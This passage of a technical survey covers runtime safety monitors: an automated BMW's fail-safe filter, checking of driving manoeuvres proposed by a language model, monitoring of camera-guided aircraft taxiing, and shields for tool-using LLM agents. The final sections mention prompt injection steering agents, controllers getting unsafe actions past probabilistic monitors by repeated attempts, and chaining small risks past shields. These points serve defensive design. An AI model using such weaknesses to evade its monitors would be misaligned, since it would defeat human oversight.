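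Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other people follow common-sense rules. Their own method is open to much the same objection, because it assumes that other people obey the law until they are seen to break it. They also object that RSS lacks a formal specification that a program could check a trajectory against. But in 2019 Hekmatnejad and colleagues had already published a way to encode the RSS rules in a temporal logic and monitor them.

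### Tests with a BMW

Pek and Althoff installed the filter in a BMW 7 Series and ran 127 driving experiments. For some experiments, they wrote a deliberately erratic planner that aimed for random speeds and swung the car from side to side with random frequency and amplitude. The car did not collide with anything in any of the experiments.

In one test with this planner, a foam dummy car stood in the lane and the BMW accelerated towards it to about 10 m/s. The filter let the BMW continue for 7 seconds, then braked it to a standstill directly in front of the dummy. In another test, a vehicle cut in from the left lane and braked hard. The BMW, travelling at 12.6 m/s, swerved onto the shoulder with a sideways acceleration of 4.1 m/s². When Pek did not allow the BMW to use the shoulder and the other vehicle started slightly further ahead, the filter braked instead. The BMW swerved most sharply,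 at 4.8 m/s², in a test with a pedestrian. Each check took between 13 and 26 milliseconds in the three situations the paper describes in detail.

These experiments show that the computation is fast enough and that a real car can follow the planned manoeuvres, but they did not involve real traffic. The vehicle that cut in existed only in the BMW's computer, and the pedestrian was a foam figure with simulated movements.

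For more complex situations, Pek and colleagues used critical scenes recorded in city traffic. The car executed only safe trajectories, even when its planner did not account for other road users. Pek describes three of these recordings in detail: the pedestrian with the phone, a left turn across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane, and a lane change in dense traffic.

The lane change shows how a fail-safe trajectory can let a car act sooner. A vehicle approaching from behind in the left lane could legally have accelerated to the speed limit, so the monitor could not yet prove that the car would be able to complete the manoeuvre, only that it would be able to return to the right lane. The car therefore started to move over. The monitor approved the whole lane change 0.6 seconds later, and the car never needed the fail-safe trajectory.

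In the left-turn and pedestrian scenes, Pek also tested the planner that ignored other road users. At the junction, the filter made the car wait and then let it turn safely. The car braked at up to 6 m/s² because the planner kept planning to accelerate, but it stood still for less than 2 seconds. In the pedestrian scene, the filter intervened repeatedly, yet the car's average speed was 4% higher than with a planner that took other people into account. Recorded road users cannot react to the automated car, however, so replays do not show how people would respond to the filter's interventions.

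### How often the filter would interrupt an ordinary drive

Pek and Althoff also measured how often the filter would intervene in normal traffic. On 13 March 2019, a person drove the BMW four times along a 17 km route between Munich and Unterschleißheim during the afternoon commute. The researchers applied the filter afterwards to recordings of the drives, treating the driver's current acceleration and steering as the plan for the next 6 seconds.

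On the drive with the most interventions, 6,056 of 6,157 checks passed and 101 failed. The researchers examined each failure by hand and judged 47 of the interventions justified and 54 to be false alarms.

| Reason the check failed | Checks | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Justified |
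| Prediction did not include right-of-way rules | 33 | False alarm |
| Solver failed although a safe manoeuvre existed | 14 | False alarm |
| Another vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | False alarm |

Most false alarms came from missing right-of-way rules. In one case the BMW was turning right while an oncoming vehicle waited to turn left into the same road. The other driver had to give way, but the prediction still included a turn in front of the BMW. Adding this rule to the prediction would remove such alarms without weakening legal safety. The seven alarms in the last row came from one vehicle that drove into a car park, where the map ended and the prediction allowed it to go anywhere.

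The false alarms make up 0.9% of all checks but 53% of the interventions. The second figure depends on how a justified intervention is defined. In the 18 cases of high uncertainty, the sensor measurements justified the intervention, but a passenger might have seen no danger. Counting these cases as false alarms would raise the share of interventions to 71%.

A percentage of checks is also hard to relate to a passenger's experience. The drives lasted 23 minutes on average, with a check roughly every 0.22 seconds, and neighbouring checks often concerned the same situation. The longest needless intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds, or about eight checks, so the 54 false alarms on the worst of the four drives must have come from at least seven separate interventions, or at least one every three or four minutes. Pek and Althoff calculate that the longest would have slowed the car by 30%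 and argue that passengers would not have noticed it immediately.

On average, the prediction took 20.1 milliseconds and the fail-safe planner took 16.1 milliseconds. At that speed, the system can run more than 20 checks a second.

Pek also tested passengers' reactions in a driving simulator. Thirty-one people experienced five dangerous motorway situations with an ordinary adaptive cruise control and with one that the filter supervised. They felt significantly safer with the filter in four of the situations and significantly more comfortable in three. Some of the difference might have come from better information alone, because only the supervised system received information about vehicles that were cutting in.

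### A language model that ranks manoeuvres

The BMW's filter checked exact paths. A language model is more likely to propose an action such as "slow down and stay in this lane", which many paths could satisfy. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) presents a system that checks such actions.

A program first describes the scene to the language model in words, including the car's speed, the available lanes and the positions of nearby vehicles. The model returns a ranked list, usually of three actions. Each combines a choice of speed (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a choice of lane (current, left or right), which gives 12 possible combinations. SanDRA translates each one into temporal logic:

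- "Accelerate" means that the acceleration is always above 0.2 m/s².
- "Follow lane" means that the car is always in its current lane.
- "Right lane" means that the car is eventually in the right lane and stays there until the end of the horizon.

SanDRA can also add traffic rules to the formula. The paper uses three German rules: keep a safe distance, do not brake abruptly without reason, and obey the speed limit. SanDRA then tests the actions in order and selects the first that passes. If none passes, or if the model's output arrives too late, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

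### When a reachable set must not be empty

In most of the earlier examples, the reachable set contained everything an untrusted controller might do, and all of it had to be safe. SanDRA's language model selects only the type of manoeuvre, and a separate planner can choose the path. A manoeuvre is therefore acceptable if there is at least one safe way to carry it out.

To test whether the car can carry out an action safely, a program computes the states the car could reach at each time step while doing so. It removes the states that would involve a collision or break a rule, and continues from the rest. If no states are left at some step, the car cannot carry out the action safely, and SanDRA rejects it.

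The program computes an over-approximation, as is usual for reachable sets, so the result may include states the car cannot reach. An empty set therefore proves that no safe state is reachable, but a non-empty set does not prove that one is, and the monitor can pass an impossible action. In a test that looks for contact with something unsafe, the same error causes only false alarms.

SanDRA models the car as a point that can accelerate by up to 6 m/s² forwards or backwards and 4 m/s² sideways. Suppose the car is rolling at 2 m/s and has to move 3.5 m sideways within 1.5 seconds to avoid an obstacle. The point can move 4.5 m sideways in that time, so the set is not empty. But a real car has to steer, and if its tightest turn has a radius of 5 m, the limit in the BMW tests, it moves only about 0.9 m sideways and hits the obstacle.

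A planner can close this gap by finding, inside the set, a specific path that a real car can drive. If it finds none, the car still has its fail-safe trajectory. But Lin and colleagues also allow a controller to execute the approved action directly. Even an exact set would not guarantee safety then, because "accelerate" covers every acceleration above 0.2 m/s², and the controller might choose one that causes a collision when a gentler one would have avoided it.

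### SanDRA at an intersection

Lin and colleagues illustrate the method with a recorded scene from a German city. The car is approaching traffic lights at 7.7 m/s and already slowing down, and there is another lane to its right. The user's instruction is "drive faster". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, returned this ranking:

1. accelerate and move to the right lane
2. keep the speed and move to the right lane
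3. decelerate and stay in the current lane

The check covered 25 steps of 0.1 seconds. For the top choice, the reachable set was very small at step 23 and empty at step 24, because the vehicle ahead was predicted to cover all that remained of it. The next choice failed for the same reason. For the last choice, the set never became empty, and a planner found a path within it. The set also never became empty when the program considered all possible movements of the other vehicles instead of only the most likely ones.

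When Lin and colleagues added the three traffic rules, the last choice failed too. The car was driving too fast to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, and the rules allow abrupt braking only as part of a fail-safe manoeuvre. SanDRA therefore switched to the fail-safe trajectory and stopped the car.

### Results with and without feedback

Lin and colleagues first tested single decisions in 800 recorded city scenes. With GPT-4o, at least one of the three proposed actions passed in 99.8% of scenes on average. After they trained the models further on recorded motorway driving, the top choice alone passed in over 99%. Putting the traffic rules into the prompt only slightly changed how often the model proposed a safe action, so they recommend enforcing the rules in the check.

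The test behind these figures was lenient. It used the recorded movements of the other vehicles rather than every movement they might have made, and it left out the traffic rules. The standard horizon was 25 steps of 0.04 seconds, so an action only had to remain possible for 1 second.

GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds on average to answer, far longer than this horizon. A small version of the open model Qwen3 took 0.67 seconds on a desktop computer. The safety check took 0.033 seconds. Checking all 12 combinations without a language model was faster than waiting for the model's answer, so the model's contribution is to indicate which safe action is preferable.

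The other test was a motorway simulation in which each decision affected the next. Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier driving system based on a language model, on four lanes with moderate traffic, four lanes with dense traffic, and five lanes with dense traffic. Each table entry lists the results in that order. A run succeeded if the car had no collision, and the distances are averages over successful runs.

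| System | Successful runs | Distance | Time steps with a fail-safe action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiLu | 93%, 53%, 77% | 117, 95, 102 m | none available |
| SanDRA, most likely movements | 83%, 73%, 83% | 114, 94, 99 m | 7%, 7%, 7% |
| The same with traffic rules | 100%, 97%, 100% | 84, 68, 73 m | 25%, 25%, 26% |
| SanDRA, all possible movements | 100%, 100%, 100% | 114, 89, 86 m | 4%, 7%, 8% |
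| The same with traffic rules | 100%, 100%, 100% | 86, 70, 72 m | 26%, 27%, 26% |

SanDRA prevented every collision when it considered all possible movements of other vehicles, but not when it considered only the most likely ones. In moderate traffic, the version that used only the most likely movements and no traffic rules had more collisions than DiLu.

Each run lasted only 6 seconds, with 30 decisions of 0.2 seconds each. The 30 runs per setting covered only ten starting situations, each repeated three times. The simulator executed the approved actions directly, and its fail-safe action was harder braking rather than a verified trajectory. The perfect scores are therefore experimental results that the proof does not fully cover.

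Even the strictest version avoided collisions and obeyed all three rules in only about 20 of 30 steps, compared with 8 to 12 for DiLu. Most runs began with the car too close to the vehicle ahead, so it was already breaking a rule before its first decision.

### Whether worst-case prediction makes cars too timid

The most common criticism of this approach is that a car prepared for everything will hardly move. In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that worst-case sets are too restrictive, especially in dense traffic, and that sudden switches to a backup plan are uncomfortable.

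The measurements only partly support this. In the motorway simulation, considering all possible movements without the traffic rules reduced the distance travelled by 2% in moderate traffic compared with DiLu, and by 7% and 16% in the two dense settings. Adding the traffic rules increased the reduction to between 26% and 29%. The rules therefore reduced the distance more than the worst-case prediction did, although the short gaps at the start of the runs account for much of the braking. The comparison also slightly favours DiLu, because the distances leave out the runs in which it crashed.

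Short horizons help keep the loss small. SanDRA looked 3 seconds ahead when it used the most likely movements but only 1.6 seconds ahead when it used all possible ones. The BMW's filter planned its fail-safe manoeuvres over 5 seconds, but the car rarely had to carry them out. The filter's false alarms came mainly from missing rules, a gap in the map and solver errors. Engineers can reduce all of these without assuming other drivers will behave well.

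Yang and colleagues propose learning how each driver behaves. Their program records a nearby vehicle's accelerations, finds the smallest ellipse that contains them and predicts only movements with accelerations inside that ellipse. If a new acceleration falls outside the ellipse, the program enlarges it. They report more efficient and comfortable driving in simulations and in experiments with real vehicles.

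The smaller sets can miss a driver who has been gentle so far but suddenly brakes harder than the ellipse allows, because the program can expand the ellipse only after observing the harder braking. Yang and colleagues note that the ellipse can include the worst-case accelerations from the start. But the ellipse never shrinks, so the prediction would then be as cautious as the one the ellipse was meant to improve on.

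## A taxiing aircraft guided by a camera: when the monitor does not know the state

A monitor can test whether a state lies in a safe set only if it has a good measurement of that state. An aircraft that steers along a runway by camera may not have one, because a neural network estimates its position from the images. If the estimate is wrong, a monitor that relies on it tests the wrong state.

### How the aircraft steers

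In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), a 24-layer network called TaxiNet takes a picture of the taxiway and returns the aircraft's position relative to the centreline. NASA has studied a similar system whose network outputs the cross-track error, which is the distance from the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the runway. A simple steering controller turns these two numbers into commands while the aircraft rolls at a low, constant speed. The network and the steering controller together make up the learned controller.

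Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched for conditions in which Boeing's experimental version of the taxiing system fails, and found some in which the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. Retraining the network on the results removed several of these failures, but not all.

Weather alone can cause such a failure. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, simulated 20 runs with a network trained only on clear mornings. Its estimates were good until rain began after 20 seconds, then deteriorated at once, and the aircraft ran off the runway in every run.

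Suppose the aircraft must stay within 6 m of the centreline and is 6.5 m away, but the network estimates 2 m. A monitor that compares the estimated distance with the limit detects nothing. In the TaxiNet case study, the network's outputs always lie within the safe range, so this monitor could never raise an alarm.

### Finding the position without the network

Collins Aerospace gave its monitor other ways to find the position, in a demonstration described in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020). According to Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, the system has three sources for the cross-track error:

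- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time. The system prefers this source.
- The vision monitor finds the centreline in the camera image with conventional edge detection. It takes over when GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best earlier estimate. The system uses it when both other sources are unavailable.

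The inertial monitor comes last because its errors grow fastest. A constant velocity error of 0.05 m/s shifts the estimated position by 3 m in a minute. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² shifts it by 0.5 m in 10 seconds and 18 m in a minute.

One program selects the source with the highest confidence, and another commands the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or stop. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve, so the aircraft makes fewer needless stops on the runway. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, with a proof that they are correct.

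To test the monitors, the team deliberately trained the network badly. One version was trained only on morning images and run at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and run at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer presents these runs as individual demonstrations, so they do not give a failure rate.

The work was part of a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) also reports tests that combined tools from Collins, the University of California, Berkeley, and the company SGT on a small real aircraft. The aircraft steered around an obstacle, and it stopped when the camera feed was noisy or obscured.

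### Measuring how close a rule came to failing

NASA's monitor for the same task, R2U2, checks rules written in temporal logic, usually once or ten times a second. Its rules are either true or false. Signal temporal logic, a related language for measured quantities, can also express how close a rule came to failing. A rule for taxiing might be

always, from 0 to 5 seconds: |y| ≤ 6

where y is the cross-track error in metres. The robustness value of a formula is a number that is positive if the formula holds and negative if it fails. It follows from a few definitions:

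- For |y| ≤ 6 at one moment, it is 6 − |y|.
- For "not p", it is the value of p with the opposite sign.
- For "p and q", it is the smaller of the two values, and for "p or q" the larger.
- For "always p", it is the smallest value of p in the time interval, and for "eventually p" the largest.

The table follows an aircraft for five seconds. The last two columns are explained below.

| Second | Distance from centreline | Margin | Furthest possible distance | Lowest possible margin |
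| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.1 m | 2.9 m | 4.9 m | 1.1 m |
| 1 | 3.8 m | 2.2 m | 5.6 m | 0.4 m |
| 2 | 4.4 m | 1.6 m | 6.2 m | −0.2 m |
| 3 | 4.9 m | 1.1 m | 6.7 m | −0.7 m |
| 4 | 4.7 m | 1.3 m | 6.5 m | −0.5 m |
| 5 | 4.1 m | 1.9 m | 5.9 m | 0.1 m |

The smallest margin is 1.1 m, so the rule holds at these six moments with a robustness of 1.1. This is also how much measurement error the verdict can tolerate. If every distance is accurate to within 1 m, the aircraft was certainly inside the limit each time. If the error can reach 1.3 m, the aircraft may have been 6.2 m from the centreline at second 3, and the verdict is uncertain.

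During the five seconds, the monitor needs a third verdict besides true and false. At second 2 the aircraft has stayed within the limit but could still cross it, so the verdict is "not yet known". From observation alone, the monitor can return "true" only at the end of the interval.

A monitor can use a reachable set to reach a verdict earlier or to give a warning. Suppose the monitor checks once a second and the aircraft rolls at 5 m/s, moves sideways at up to 0.9 m/s and needs 2 seconds to brake to a stop. Before the next check, the aircraft can move 0.9 m sideways. If it then brakes, it can move another 0.9 m, because its sideways speed falls to zero along with its forward speed. So it can end up 1.8 m further out than it is now, as the last two columns show.

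At seconds 0 and 1, every position in the reachable set is within 6 m, so the monitor can let the aircraft continue for another second and still stop it in time. At second 2 the aircraft might reach 6.2 m, so the monitor has to brake while the aircraft is still 1.6 m inside the limit. Braking at once stops it at 5.3 m or less. In this example the aircraft would have turned back by itself, so the intervention is a false alarm.

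### NASA's rules for taxiing

The rules need suitable thresholds. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu (2022), finds them with SYSAI, a statistical program that runs simulations and focuses on conditions near the boundary between success and failure. The researchers varied the aircraft's starting position and heading. Almost no runs succeeded when success meant staying within 30 feet (9 m) of the centreline, about half succeeded when the limit was 40 feet, and all succeeded when it was 50 feet.

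With the 40-foot limit, the system worked well only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. The network had learned from images taken at 9 a.m. Earlier images were too dark, and in the afternoon the aircraft's own shadow fell on the runway. A later version of the work, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann (2024), has a rule that the system may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. It also finds that performance drops after 2 p.m., so the rule allows half an hour of poorer performance.

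Other rules concern the aircraft's movement. For example, the aircraft must not be near the right edge of the runway and pointing toward it for more than 10 seconds. At 5 m/s and an angle of 5 degrees, it would move 4.4 m sideways in that time, so the threshold for "near the edge" has to leave at least that much room. R2U2 also checks that the network's outputs neither freeze nor jump, and that the system does not switch between components too often.

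Such formulas are easy to get wrong. The 2022 paper describes a rule that raises an alarm if a large heading error lasts more than 10 seconds. As printed, the formula requires that, at every moment, the error is above 10 degrees until, within 9 seconds, it is at most 8 degrees. An error of 9 degrees meets neither condition, so it triggers an alarm at once. The intended rule is probably that whenever the error exceeds 10 degrees, it must fall to 8 degrees or less within 9 seconds.

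R2U2 can switch to a second network instead of stopping the aircraft. In the simulations, one network performed better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the lens. The other was less accurate but less sensitive to dirt, so the monitor selects it when a spot appears on a critical part of the lens. He and Schumann describe the monitor's judgement that the chosen network is safe as assured, but the evidence for it is statistical because it comes from simulated runs.

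Formal analysis can also produce such rules. *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Pasareanu, 2024) replaces the network with a simplified description and derives the conditions its outputs must satisfy for the whole system to be safe. A monitor can then check these conditions during operation.

### Keeping every possible position

If no sensor gives the exact position, the monitor can keep a set that contains every position consistent with the measurements and the model of motion. It lets the learned controller continue only if all of these positions are safe.

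Suppose the aircraft is between 2 and 4 m to the right of the centreline. It can move sideways by up to 0.9 m in one second, so a second later it can be between 1.1 and 4.9 m to the right. A new GPS estimate of 4 m, with an error of at most 1.5 m, puts it between 2.5 and 5.5 m. Only positions between 2.5 and 4.9 m fit both ranges. If the ranges did not overlap, the sensor or the model would have to be wrong.

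The aircraft needs 1.8 m to continue for one more second and then stop, so a position of up to 4.2 m is safe. The middle of the range, 3.7 m, is within this limit, but the far end, 4.9 m, is not, so the monitor has to brake.

The size of the error determines how much of the runway the learned controller can use:

| Largest possible error | Learned controller may act if the estimate is within | Width of this region |
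| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 m | 4.2 m of the centreline | 8.4 m |
| 0.5 m | 3.7 m | 7.4 m |
| 1.3 m | 2.9 m | 5.8 m |
| 3 m | 1.2 m | 2.4 m |
| More than 4.2 m | nowhere | none |

A network could report an uncertainty with each estimate, so that the monitor doesn't always have to assume the largest error. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) studies such uncertainties for an aircraft that uses a camera to land.

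*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a general theory of this method. The monitor permits only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the data. Ruling out more states can add permitted actions but never removes any. If no action is permitted, a backup takes over.

They also prove a limit on what any monitor can achieve. Suppose continuing is safe in one state and unsafe in another. Let α be the largest acceptable probability of permitting an unsafe action in the second state, and β the probability of refusing to continue in the first. Let δ measure how well the data distinguish the two states, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if the monitor can always tell them apart. Then

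α + β + δ ≥ 1

If the camera images and all other data are the same in both states, a monitor that permits an action 95% of the time in the state where it is safe also permits it 95% of the time in the state where it is unsafe. With δ = 0.3, the inequality still gives a probability of at least 65% that the monitor permits the action in the unsafe state. The monitor can avoid this only by choosing an action that is safe in both states, such as braking, or by relying on a proof that the unsafe state cannot occur.

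The set also has to contain the true state at every check. If each check has a 0.1% chance of missing it, a three-minute taxi run with one check per second has up to an 18% chance of missing it at least once. Errors also add up across variables. If each of 13 independent ranges has a 95% chance of containing its variable's true value, the chance that all of them do is only 51%.

A monitor that tests proposed actions one by one is also vulnerable to repeated attempts. Suppose it wrongly accepts an unsafe action 5% of the time, and these errors are independent. A controller that keeps proposing unsafe actions has a 40% chance of getting one accepted within 10 attempts and a 92% chance within 50. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend computing the whole set of permitted actions from the state estimate, using a method without random errors, so that proposing more actions gives the controller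 no advantage. Their paper contains proofs but no experiments.

### A recovery plan that needs no camera

A fixed error bound does not help when rain can make the network's errors arbitrarily large. Sinha and colleagues therefore assume the bound only while the network works normally, and prepare for its failure. Their method builds on model predictive control, in which a program plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

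At each step, their program computes two plans that begin with the same action. The normal plan uses the camera, while the fallback plan may use only measurements that remain reliable without it, which for the aircraft means its speed. The fallback plan must end in a recovery set, where the system can stay safe without the camera, as an aircraft stopped on the runway can.

The program applies a trajectory-based check to the fallback plan, using the plan's reachable set from every state within the error bound. If the network fails at the next step, the aircraft can follow the fallback plan it computed while the estimate was still good. Black-box Simplex also stores a plan before anything goes wrong.

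In a simulation, a drone had to cross a road. If its camera failed, it had to land, but not on the road. The version with the fallback plan slowed down before the road and crossed only once it had a plan for landing on the far side. A version that looked for a landing plan only after the camera failed came down on the road.

For the aircraft, Sinha and colleagues set the error bound at 1.3 m and 7 degrees. A larger bound makes normal driving more cautious, while a smaller one triggers the fallback more often. To detect when the network's error exceeds the bound, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It usually reconstructs images poorly when they are unlike its training data, so the reconstruction error can serve as an alarm.

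They set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, the method used to calibrate the learned filters for cameras. From each calibration run in which the error in the position estimate exceeded its bound, they took the value of the alarm signal when this first happened. With 99 of these runs and a 5% risk, the monitor would raise an alarm whenever the signal rises above the fifth-lowest value. Using only the first failure in each run avoids the problem that successive images resemble one another.

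The researchers recorded 100 calibration runs and then tested the system on 900 new ones with varying weather. With a permitted risk of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the fallback interrupted would otherwise have ended in failure. The other interventions were false alarms, even though the alarm almost never sounded while the position estimate was within its bound. This is possible because an estimate can often be poor for a while without causing an accident.

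The method needed far fewer examples than the 40,000 images used to train the network, but it needs more as the permitted risk shrinks. A 5% risk requires at least 20 calibration runs with a failure, and a risk of one in a billion would require about a billion such runs. The guarantee also weakens if the weather in operation differs from the weather during calibration. After an alarm, the aircraft stays stopped, because the method has no procedure for returning control to the network.

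### Unfamiliar images and unsafe positions

The autoencoder is an anomaly detector, which flags inputs that differ from the training data, while a property monitor checks whether the aircraft will stay on the runway. The two can disagree. The autoencoder may flag a newly painted marking even though the network still estimates the position correctly, or it may accept an ordinary-looking image on which the network makes a large error.

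He and colleagues found a similar difference with dirt on the lens. In many parts of the image, a dark spot had no effect on steering, but one near the horizon or close to the front wheel could cause the system to fail. An alarm based only on the size of the spot would often stop the aircraft needlessly, so their monitor also considers where the spot is.

Cofer's system uses its anomaly detector only to decide when the network may resume control after a slowdown or halt. The position monitors determine whether the aircraft is safe. Sinha and colleagues use theirs to trigger recovery, but they calibrate it against actual position errors and separately ensure that the recovery will work. A poor detector then causes more needless stops but does not raise the permitted risk.

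### When one fault disables both

A common-cause failure occurs when one event disables several components meant to protect against each other's faults. If the network and its monitor use the same camera, rain or dirt can cause errors in both.

Suppose each of them fails in one run in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail in one run in a million. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, both fail in about one run in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

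Some of NASA's rules depend directly on the network they are meant to check. The rule about the edge of the runway takes the cross-track error from the network's output, so if the network wrongly places the aircraft on the centreline, the rule detects no violation. The rules about dirt and brightness do not use this estimate, but they use the same camera. He and Schumann add navigation data such as GPS, though they do not treat it as verified.

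Collins's GPS and inertial monitors use other sensors but still depend partly on the camera, because the vision monitor can reset the GPS position and provide the inertial monitor's starting point. An error caused by a dirty lens could spread to both and remain after the lens is clean. Keeping a separate estimate from each sensor would make such an error easier to detect, because the estimates would start to diverge.

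### What aviation guidance requires

ASTM International's standard F3269 covers this kind of architecture. The 2017 edition dealt with the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft, and the November 2021 edition covers aircraft systems more generally. The standard applies to the components around a complex function, whereas the draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 covers the machine learning itself.

*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) compares F3269 with NASA's preliminary recommendations. Under the 2021 standard, the monitor must receive assured data, and the recovery function must be ready when the monitor selects it. Exactly one source may control the output at any time. Designers also have to handle delays and sudden changes when control switches between sources.

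NASA's recommendations are largely similar. The monitor should be simpler than the system it observes and as independent of it as possible. It should keep working in the conditions that make that system fail, but a monitor that uses the same camera may not. It has to detect an impending violation early enough for the backup to act, and engineers must verify that the backup works from any state in which it might take over. Sinha and colleagues meet this last requirement by planning the recovery before each action.

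Cofer asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing, the monitor adds up GPS velocities and the backup brakes, and both tasks are much simpler than interpreting images. For tasks such as recognising an obstacle, a simple alternative may not exist.

The two documents differ on how much checking the learned component itself needs. F3269 supports using a monitor with functions that have not gone through the usual development process, although it warns against using one to make up for poor design. Brat and Pai want the usual obligations to still apply even with a monitor, because the monitor and the learned component may interact in ways that can't be seen by examining either alone.

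## Language-model agents: the same check when the states are facts and the actions are tool calls

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by making tool calls, such as reading a file or sending an email. Unlike the taxiing aircraft, it has no position for a monitor to measure. The danger is often in the order of the calls. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an instruction planted in an email or web page can steer an agent into a harmful sequence of calls that each look ordinary. A monitor can still check whether the agent is in a safe set if it represents the agent's state as a few yes/no facts, such as whether the agent has opened a confidential file.

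### From a rule to a list of permitted actions

Suppose an agent can open a confidential file and put emails in an outbox. The mail server sends each email some time later, and the agent cannot recall it. The rule is that no email may leave the outbox once the agent has opened the file.

A monitor automaton tracks such a rule by moving between states as it reads events, here three states: file unopened, file opened, and rule broken. Programs can generate these automata from temporal logic formulas. Abate, Feron and Coogan warn in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* that the automaton may not report a violation until it is unavoidable. If the agent opens the file while an email is waiting to be sent, the automaton still reports "not yet known", although nothing can stop the email.

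To find such states in advance, engineers combine the automaton with a model of the environment. In this example the model has two states, an empty outbox and a waiting email. The combination has six states, or five if the two where the rule is broken are counted as one.

| State | File opened | Email waiting | Safe actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | no | no | open the file, write an email, wait |
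| B | no | yes | write an email, wait |
| C | yes | no | wait |
| D | yes | yes | none |
| E | rule broken | | none |

A program starts with the states that do not break the rule, A to D, and removes any state where every action could lead outside the remaining set. It removes D, because the server may send the email whatever the agent does. In A, B and C the agent can wait without leaving the set, so the program stops. These three states are the winning region of a game in which the environment tries to break the rule. The agent may take only actions whose possible outcomes are all in the winning region, so it may not open the file in B or write an email in C.

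States A to D make up the constraint set, and A to C are the discrete counterpart of the viability kernel. State D is like the car that has not yet hit the wall but can no longer stop. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) also defines the set of state-action pairs that lead back into the kernel. This set corresponds to the list of safe actions in the table.

A safety filter built this way is called a shield. *Shield Synthesis* (2015) developed the method for hardware designs, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted it to learned controllers. One of its examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Once the valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds, and up to 2 litres can flow in per second. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening when the level is above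 93 litres.

The shield designed by Alshiekh and colleagues can either give the learner a list of permitted actions or replace a forbidden action after the learner has chosen it. If the learner ranks several actions, the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one, as SanDRA does with driving manoeuvres. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as the model allows. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation whatever the learner did afterwards.

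### When some risk is unavoidable

A shield of this kind blocks an action even if the chance of harm is tiny. If almost any tool call could cause harm, the shield may leave the agent with few permitted actions. Some shields therefore block an action only if it raises the risk by more than a chosen factor. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that this does not limit the total risk, because a controller can take one small permitted risk after another.

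They also prove that no shield can both enforce a limit on the total risk and never interfere with a controller that stays within it. Suppose a coin toss leads to one of two situations, each with a harmless action and one that certainly causes harm, and the limit is a 50% chance of harm. A controller that takes the harmful action only after heads stays within the limit, as does one that takes it only after tails, but one that takes it in both cases always causes harm. After either result, the shield has no information about what the controller would have done after the other. To enforce the limit, it has to block the harmful action after at least one result, which interferes with the controller that takes the harmful action only after that result.

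### Bounding the risk from logs

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) built a filter that enforces such a limit without knowing the probabilities in advance. The filter reduces the agent's transcript to yes/no facts and sorts tool calls into a fixed list of types. Once harm has occurred, no later state counts as safe. The backup controller is a single action, HALT, which is always available, hands control to a human and ends the task safely.

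Let V_k(s) be the highest probability of harm within k more steps from state s. It is 1 if harm has already occurred and 0 after HALT. In every other state V₀ is 0, and

V_k(s) = max over permitted actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{k−1}(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum covers all possible next states. In the quadrotor's game, the disturbance was the opponent. Here the controller is the opponent, because the formula assumes that it always picks the most dangerous permitted action. The result therefore holds for every controller that respects the filter, including one that remembers the whole conversation or chooses at random. An operator can replace the language model without repeating the calculation.

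Baheri and Wei estimate P from logs and allow for sampling error. With n observations of a state-action pair that has K possible outcomes, the estimate may be wrong by up to

β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2^K − 2) · R/δ ) )

where R is the number of such pairs and 1 − δ is the confidence that all the estimates are within their limits. The radius β measures the sum of the errors in all outcome probabilities. Shifting probability from a safe outcome to a harmful one changes both, so the harmful one can gain at most β/2.

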